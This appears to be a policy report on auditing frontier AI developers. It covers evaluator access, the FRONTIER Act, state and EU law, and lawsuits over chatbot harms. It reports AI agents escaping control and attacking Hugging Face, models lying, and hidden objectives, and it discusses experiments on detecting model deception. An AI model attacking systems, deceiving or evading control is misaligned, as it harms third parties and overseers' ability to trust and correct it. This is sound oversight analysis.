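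- **People and documents.** Interviews, meeting records and alert logs show what staff knew and what they did about it.

Deeper access can determine whether an audit finds a problem. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an earlier exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send queries did not.

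The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had narrower access. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. They worked largely from records. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after the researchers had pointed out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

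### How much access is enough?

Goyal and colleagues measured what an auditor gains from additional access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor and varied three resources: how much of the model a probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, as a proxy for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

The probes had three tasks. The first was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, a common test for discrimination. The second was to detect when a developer had replaced a model's real response with its response to a different input. The third was to detect lies by four open-weight language models.

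For the second and third tasks, the score is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More access | More data | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Cuts the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Cuts the error by 0.02–0.10 |
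| Detecting swapped responses | Raises the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Adds little beyond about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | First visible layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

The fairness result makes sense because the gap is in the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to measure it. But a swapped response looks plausible from the outside, and the probe could do no better than chance at detecting one until it had access to more than the final prediction.

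In the lie-detection tests, access to one layer's activations made up for having far fewer transcripts. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the internal layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and the layer closest to the output, they scored 0.92, and with that layer and 3,000 transcripts they scored 0.98. A developer might therefore give an auditor one layer of activations and plenty of data instead of the weights.

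But the probes were much worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, the score for the Llama model was 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The training examples came from models that researchers had instructed to lie, so the probes may partly have learned to recognize the effects of that instruction. An auditor looking for unprompted deception should not rely on the 0.98.

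These results come from three controlled experiments and may not hold for audits in general. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, the largest language model had 72 billion parameters, and a better probe might do more with the same resources. The experiments also left out documents and interviews, which were central to METR's work at Anthropic. The results are still a good reason not to write one access level for all audits into an order. Goyal and colleagues recommend specifying the access, data and computing power needed for each purpose.

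### Who picks and pays the auditor?

Developers currently choose their evaluators and can turn them away. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned away AISI in September, raising fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying on donations. It accepts no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although developers give it free use of their models. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It still depends on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

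Anthropic has chosen Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator is an outside team that works inside the company it evaluates. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in September 2026, it had not settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report its findings.

Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) and Accenture announced a multi-year partnership to sell AI services to businesses, which includes a dedicated business group and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Faculty's evaluators may well be honest and skilled, but a damaging report on Anthropic could hurt Accenture's sales. Faculty would not qualify under a purchasing clause that required the auditor to have no other business ties to the developer.

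An auditor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the firings could make other employees more cautious in interviews. An audit requirement should protect employees who answer an auditor's questions truthfully.

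### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8.

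Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text, but redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

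AI developers worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor. One proposal is to have the developer's employees observe the evaluators as they work, but this could discourage staff from speaking openly. Another is to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time, but this would reduce an already small supply of auditors and make each of them more dependent on one company.

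More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* suggests a compromise in which the company could correct factual errors and flag information that would create a security risk, but an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The published version would include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. Under this rule, Anthropic could have kept its training methods secret, but the reviewer would have confirmed that each redaction was necessary.

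### A lesson from financial auditing

Financial audits have the same conflict of interest, because large companies usually choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a separate body, inspects and disciplines the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar nonprofit for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw accreditation from a careless auditor.

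An audit mandate needs someone to check the auditors. Otherwise a developer could look for the most lenient firm, and strict firms would lose business. The proposal would also make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardize their contracts and require a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and developers. The FRONTIER Act takes a related approach by having the government license private verification bodies. Even without such a law, a president could tell agencies to accept audit reports only from firms that meet these conditions.

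### Are audits ready to become mandatory?

There are too few qualified auditors for every developer to get a thorough audit soon. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. METR spent 11 weeks on a few questions at one company. At that pace, one team would need 66 weeks to do the same work at each of the six companies that signed the September accord in turn. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia and hire specialists as subcontractors. Consulting firms could add staff faster but are more likely to have business ties to the developers. A mandate could begin with the few most capable developers and expand as the field grows.

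The lack of agreed standards is harder to fix with money. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says the problem gets worse when agents work together and calls the situation "a mess". This is a serious objection to asking an auditor to certify that a model is safe, but less so to compliance checks, since an auditor can establish from records whether a company ran a promised test before releasing a model. A mandate could require those checks first, and ask for published opinions on adequacy without making a release depend on those opinions.

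Auditors could also leak secrets or have them stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed its public-facing systems in the other. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but an auditor that held a frontier model's weights would be a much more attractive target. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices, under strict confidentiality agreements. They point out that companies already trust financial auditors and security testers with sensitive information. Developers can also reduce the risk by giving auditors only the access a task requires, though auditors should have some say in what access that is.

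Finally, a favorable audit could give the public false comfort. A reader may see that a developer "passed" without noticing that the auditor examined one system, relied on the company's own data and finished before the latest model existed. Assurance levels and expiry dates would help if companies had to publish them with the result. METR's record suggests that outside reviewers will deliver unwelcome findings, since it rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May and found gaps in two companies' monitoring. But METR had no fees to lose, and Faculty does not appear to have published an embedded evaluation yet, so it is too early to know whether a firm with commercial ties to a developer would be as blunt.

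## The same duties in statute: the FRONTIER Act, state laws and the EU

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would require large AI developers to undergo outside audits and let the government license the organizations that carry out the most demanding ones. Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) introduced it on July 23, 2026. It is the most complete US plan so far for the duties that a president might otherwise try to impose by executive order.

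The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that the two had released in June and then split up by subject. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lau and colleagues reported that by December 1 Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte. The bill will die if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again under the new Democratic majorities.

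### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Any company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on a company's finances over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company that moves up a tier keeps all its earlier duties.

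Suppose that Congress passes the bill and an invented company, Northlight, grows as follows:

| Date | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | $20 million | $700 million | Frontier developer | A public report with each new model; incident reports to Commerce within 72 hours |
| January 2030 | $400 million | $3 billion | Large | A public safety framework; an annual compliance audit; registration; reports about every three months on risks from internal use |
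| January 2032 | $6 billion | $14 billion | Very large | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

Northlight would have 90 days after entering each higher tier to meet its main new duties.

A company must meet both financial thresholds to move up a tier. If Northlight spent $14 billion on research but sold almost nothing, it would stay in the lowest tier and never need an audit. This is a serious gap, because a developer could keep a dangerous model for its own use without an audit. Commerce could not close the gap by regulation, since the bill allows it to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. Nor could it lower the threshold of 10^26 operations if better training methods produced dangerous models with less computation.

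The incident-reporting requirement applies to every tier and covers loss of control over a model, even during a test. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents would therefore probably have qualified, though the AI Kill Switch Act might exclude it. But the 72-hour reporting period begins only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until several days later, so a report might have come too late to help Hugging Face.

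### Compulsory frameworks and audits

The bill requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The bill doesn't list red-team tests that the developer must run, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements, which could include particular tests. If those requirements were vague, a developer could still design easy tests for itself.

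"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes gradual harms, such as a chatbot worsening the mental health of thousands of users.

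The annual audit checks whether the developer has followed its framework. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Northlight would have to give its auditor the relevant records, systems and staff. To protect its secrets, Northlight could require the auditor to read documents on Northlight's premises and forbid note-taking. It would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

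An IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It would report at least every six months to Commerce and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not negotiate the wording before officials read it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on the plan. If a new ability or a change to the model undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. This is a good way to handle audits that go out of date before the next one is due.

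The standard an IVO would apply is more questionable. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Its expected damage would be $10 billion, so it would pass easily. Many people would reject that risk, especially since much of the loss would fall on strangers while the developer received much of the benefit.

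Commerce would license an IVO only if it was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for its assessments. It would have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim can prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This protection might attract more firms to a field with very few auditors, but it would leave the risk of losing their license as their main reason to be careful.

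The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after Commerce licenses the first one with capacity to take a client, so it would never begin if Commerce licensed none. A hostile or understaffed administration could therefore block the bill's most important audit without repealing anything.

### Emergency orders, and the president's place in them

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

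If Northlight's IVO reached that conclusion on March 1, 2033, its referral would be due by March 4. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. He would first have to give Northlight a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. If he issued the order on March 5, it could proceed like this:

1. Northlight would have until March 15 to ask for a hearing. Suppose it does so on March 10.
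2. The Secretary would have to hold the hearing and rule by April 9. He would have to show Northlight the information he relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order.
3. If he upheld the order, it would lapse on April 16 unless he issued a final order with written reasons. Without a hearing, it could last 45 days.
4. A final order issued on April 16 would last 90 days, until July 15. He could renew it only after making a new finding.

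Northlight could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but until that order was issued, no court could review the provisional one except on constitutional grounds. The company could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. The export controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, so a similar emergency order might end before an ordinary court challenge could begin. But Anthropic had no right to a hearing in June, and under the bill the committees overseeing Commerce would receive a copy of any order within three days.

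The maximum civil penalty for disobeying an order is $10 million per violation per day, so Northlight could owe $420 million for ignoring the provisional order for the 42 days from March 5 to April 16. Anyone who willfully violated an order could also face up to 10 years in prison.

The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which developed the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to demand fixes before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill may already allow some of this, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a serious risk can be present today even if the disaster is a year away. But a court might give more weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", so Congress should clarify the definition.

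The emergency provisions would also take power away from the president. Section 8 makes these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other restriction imposed because of such a risk. A president who relied on an executive order instead would fall into Jackson's third category, acting against the expressed will of Congress. But the clause does not cover restrictions imposed for other reasons, so Commerce might still send a letter like the one to Anthropic and argue that its purpose was to keep technology from foreign military intelligence services.

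### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its own draft bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require safety frameworks, reports on new models and outside evaluations. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

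The main difference is that Commerce could not suspend a model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

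Safety advocates objected strongly to the draft. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, who pointed out that Commerce would have to explain why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would owe its explanation no deference. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin thought the draft would protect the public less than existing law does, partly because it seemed to stop states from suspending dangerous models.

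Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable". He thought it gave auditors better access than the FRONTIER Act did, but was weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He also criticized the lack of licensing for auditors. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, argued that the draft fell short even of the framework Anthropic published in June.

Anthropic lost two models to a shutdown in June, so it has an interest in limiting shutdowns. But Bullock accepted that someone who cared about safety might also want to limit these powers, because a president could abuse them against a company he disliked. Getting a judge's approval need not take long, since federal courts can issue temporary orders within hours. The draft's heavy burden of proof is harder to defend, because the developer often has the best evidence about a new model.

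Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal policy work, replied that the draft translated existing ideas into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to clarify that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating developers' ability to shut models down. Anthropic also promised to reconsider the risk thresholds and propose measures against shopping for lenient auditors, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

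The same article reports that David Sacks, on the other side, argued that the draft's lower threshold for frontier systems could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups. The FRONTIER Act addresses this concern better than a compute threshold alone would, because its audits apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion.

### Amodei's November plan

Dario Amodei asks for much more in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The FRONTIER Act requires no such wait. Its emergency orders can cover development, but only after the Secretary identifies an imminent catastrophic risk.

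A fixed wait would give testers time they often lack. Apollo, for example, had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. But the wait would also delay safe models, and competitors abroad would not have to wait. The rule would also need a workable definition of "much stronger", because a developer could otherwise avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that protect them from competition. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic could afford compliance costs that might ruin a smaller rival. But it doesn't show that the rules would be bad for the public, and lawmakers could address much of the concern by exempting smaller developers. Lawmakers should be more suspicious of provisions that mainly benefit Anthropic, such as a high burden of proof for shutting down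 a model.

### State laws already in force

American frontier developers already have some legal duties under California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025).

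These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and report regularly to the state's emergency office on risks from models they use internally, as O'Melveny explains. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't require an audit. California lawmakers considered compulsory third-party audits in a broader 2024 bill, but Newsom vetoed it, and the new law focuses on transparency, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *California Enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)* (2025).

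New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also relies on published safety plans and on incident reports due within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups with the California and New York laws.

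The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this, and California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). Under SB 53, a developer can choose its own safety plan and change it, but can't violate it or lie about it. A developer that promises less therefore has fewer ways to break the law. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks are meant to prevent this.

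### California sues OpenAI

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under older, more general laws, for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance (an activity that harms a whole community). He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

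OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI said it had lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement or each person misled as a separate violation. The state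 also wants OpenAI to give up related profits and change how it tests models. A court order on testing could matter more than the payments, because it might impose some of the duties that SB 53 leaves out.

### Testing and outside evaluation in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has stricter testing requirements than the state laws, and it covers American companies that offer their models in Europe. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

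These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later, so it has had little time to use it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. The Commission can also examine a model and, if necessary, restrict it or remove it from the European market.

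A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to test their models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early enough and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become important because there are so few evaluators.

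The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

An American order requiring red-teaming would therefore add less than it might seem to, at least for developers that sell in Europe. It could mainly extend testing to models used only internally and give US officials access to red-teaming results, which the Commission has no duty to share with them.

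### The December 2025 order against state laws

Trump has tried to reduce such duties at the state level. On December 11, 2025, he signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered "onerous". Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) explain in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the order also directed the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband funding for states with such laws, and other agencies to review their own grants. The administration argued that a patchwork of state rules would make it harder to compete with China.

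An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out soon after Trump signed the order. Congress can override state laws by statute, as it did when it stopped states from regulating airline prices and routes. But Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the administration is trying to achieve a similar result through lawsuits and coordination between agencies. A company must keep obeying the state law until a court blocks it or the state changes it.

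The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, to bring these cases. According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force would argue that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. The conflict argument is weak against laws like SB 53 because there are few binding federal rules on frontier safety.

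The clearest example of federal litigation involves a Colorado law that requires developers to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems used in areas such as hiring and health care. xAI sued to block the law in April. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later and argued that the law itself encourages discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The intervention fits the order's policy, though the task force's role is unclear. A ruling against Colorado on that ground would do little to help a developer challenge a duty to publish a safety plan.

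The threat to funding could be more effective, because the broadband program is worth $42.5 billion. But Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 other states and the District of Columbia also objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress did not tie the broadband money to a state's AI laws, they could cite the 2018 ruling against Trump's conditions on grants to cities.

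### How far would Congress override the states?

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The order cannot do this. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

States could still protect children, set conditions for their own purchases and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. Bonta's suit against OpenAI would probably survive, because unfair competition and nuisance laws apply to all kinds of businesses.

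Supporters of the June draft want one set of rules for the whole country. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called restricting the states "a generational mistake", because they have acted on technology while Congress has stalled, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

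The trade would be reasonable if the federal audits began. But the state laws could lose their force when the bill passed, before Commerce had written rules and licensed the first IVO. A safer bill would keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement started. Trahan's reported revision would solve much of the problem by overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audit and disclosure duties for developers that use AI to build better AI.

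### What a statute can add

Congress can set penalties large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Refusing to answer a Defense Production Act survey carries a maximum fine of $10,000, but under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that refused to let its IVO see the necessary records could owe $1 million a day.

Congress can also fund the testing. A president can tell CAISI to test every frontier model but can't give it money Congress hasn't provided. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center through 2029, although a separate spending law would still have had to supply the money. The FRONTIER Act makes large developers pay fees to cover the cost of registration but includes no similar budget for testing.

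Only a statute can reliably bind a later president to the bill's hearings and court review. An executive order also could not give auditors immunity from state lawsuits or assign every challenge to one court.

A statute lasts until Congress repeals it, unless it includes an expiry date. The June draft's audit duties and limits on state laws would have expired after three years unless renewed. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. Its duties could still weaken in practice if the Justice Department stopped enforcing them, but the bill would also let state attorneys general sue developers over missed audits and reports.

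## Who pays for harm: lawsuits and proposed liability laws

A fine for a missed audit goes to the government, so people injured by an AI model usually have to seek compensation under tort law, which is mostly state law and lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. The best-known American cases concern teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. No such case appears to have reached a jury verdict by early December 2026.

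### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app offers chatbots that play characters, and he grew attached to one based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became withdrawn and his mental health declined. He died in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with the chatbot. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, with claims including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices.

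In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue.

Product liability law covers only products, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Courts also generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. Conway drew on a Florida case about a Lyft driver who hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app distracted him. The Florida court treated the app as a product because the claim was about its design rather than the information it displayed. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from design choices, such as not checking users' ages and giving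 the chatbots human mannerisms. This distinction will be hard to apply in other cases, because a chatbot's design affects people mainly through what it writes.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech, without explaining how the two were alike. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question about whether a company that leaves a decision to an AI model has made an expressive choice.

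*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis "cursory". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that defense lawyers would take the words "at this stage" as an invitation to try again later.

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, and the court dismissed it, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. No appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings, so other judges can follow them but don't have to.

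### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began telling it about suicidal thoughts. After his death in 2025, his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists their claims as wrongful death, unfair competition, and strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn.

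The parents allege that OpenAI could block conversations seeking copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they can prove this, it would be good evidence that a safer design was available. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which represents the parents, says they also expect to show that OpenAI's safety team objected to releasing the model, GPT-4o. A plaintiff whose case survives dismissal can generally demand relevant internal documents, so a lawsuit can reveal test results that a developer never published.

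OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argues that he misused ChatGPT, since its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

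In February 2026, a California Superior Court judge put Raine and 11 other cases under joint management as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 cases by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service, and the court does not appear to have ruled on this yet. The litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

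### The closest verdict so far

In 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a minor through the design of their platforms and awarded millions of dollars. The companies asked the judge to overturn the verdict, citing the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. On June 9 the judge refused because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

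The ruling helps people suing chatbot companies because their claims are also based on design. Section 230 should matter less in their cases because a chatbot generates its own answers. But the free-speech defense may be stronger for AI companies, because a chatbot's flattering manner is harder to separate from its words than endless scrolling is from the posts on a page.

Even if these defenses fail, a plaintiff has to prove the rest of the case. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites gamblers who sued the betting company DraftKings over addictive design. A federal court dismissed the claims because New York product liability law requires a physical injury.

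### What a plaintiff must prove

| Legal theory | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer had a duty of care, fell short of the standard of care, and caused the harm as a result. |
| Product liability | The model or app is a product, its design or warnings were defective, and the defect caused the harm. |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is highly dangerous even with reasonable care, and that danger caused the harm. |

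Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay even if it was careful. A demolition company whose explosives break a neighbor's windows, for example, has to pay for the windows however well it planned the blast. No American court appears to have applied this rule to training or releasing an AI model.

Product liability is often called strict too, because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. But in cases about a product's design, courts in many states ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost, which is close to the question in a negligence case.

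To prove causation, the plaintiff normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If a terrorist used a model to help make a pathogen, the developer could argue that the same instructions were in textbooks. A study showing that the model greatly improved novices' laboratory work would weaken that defense.

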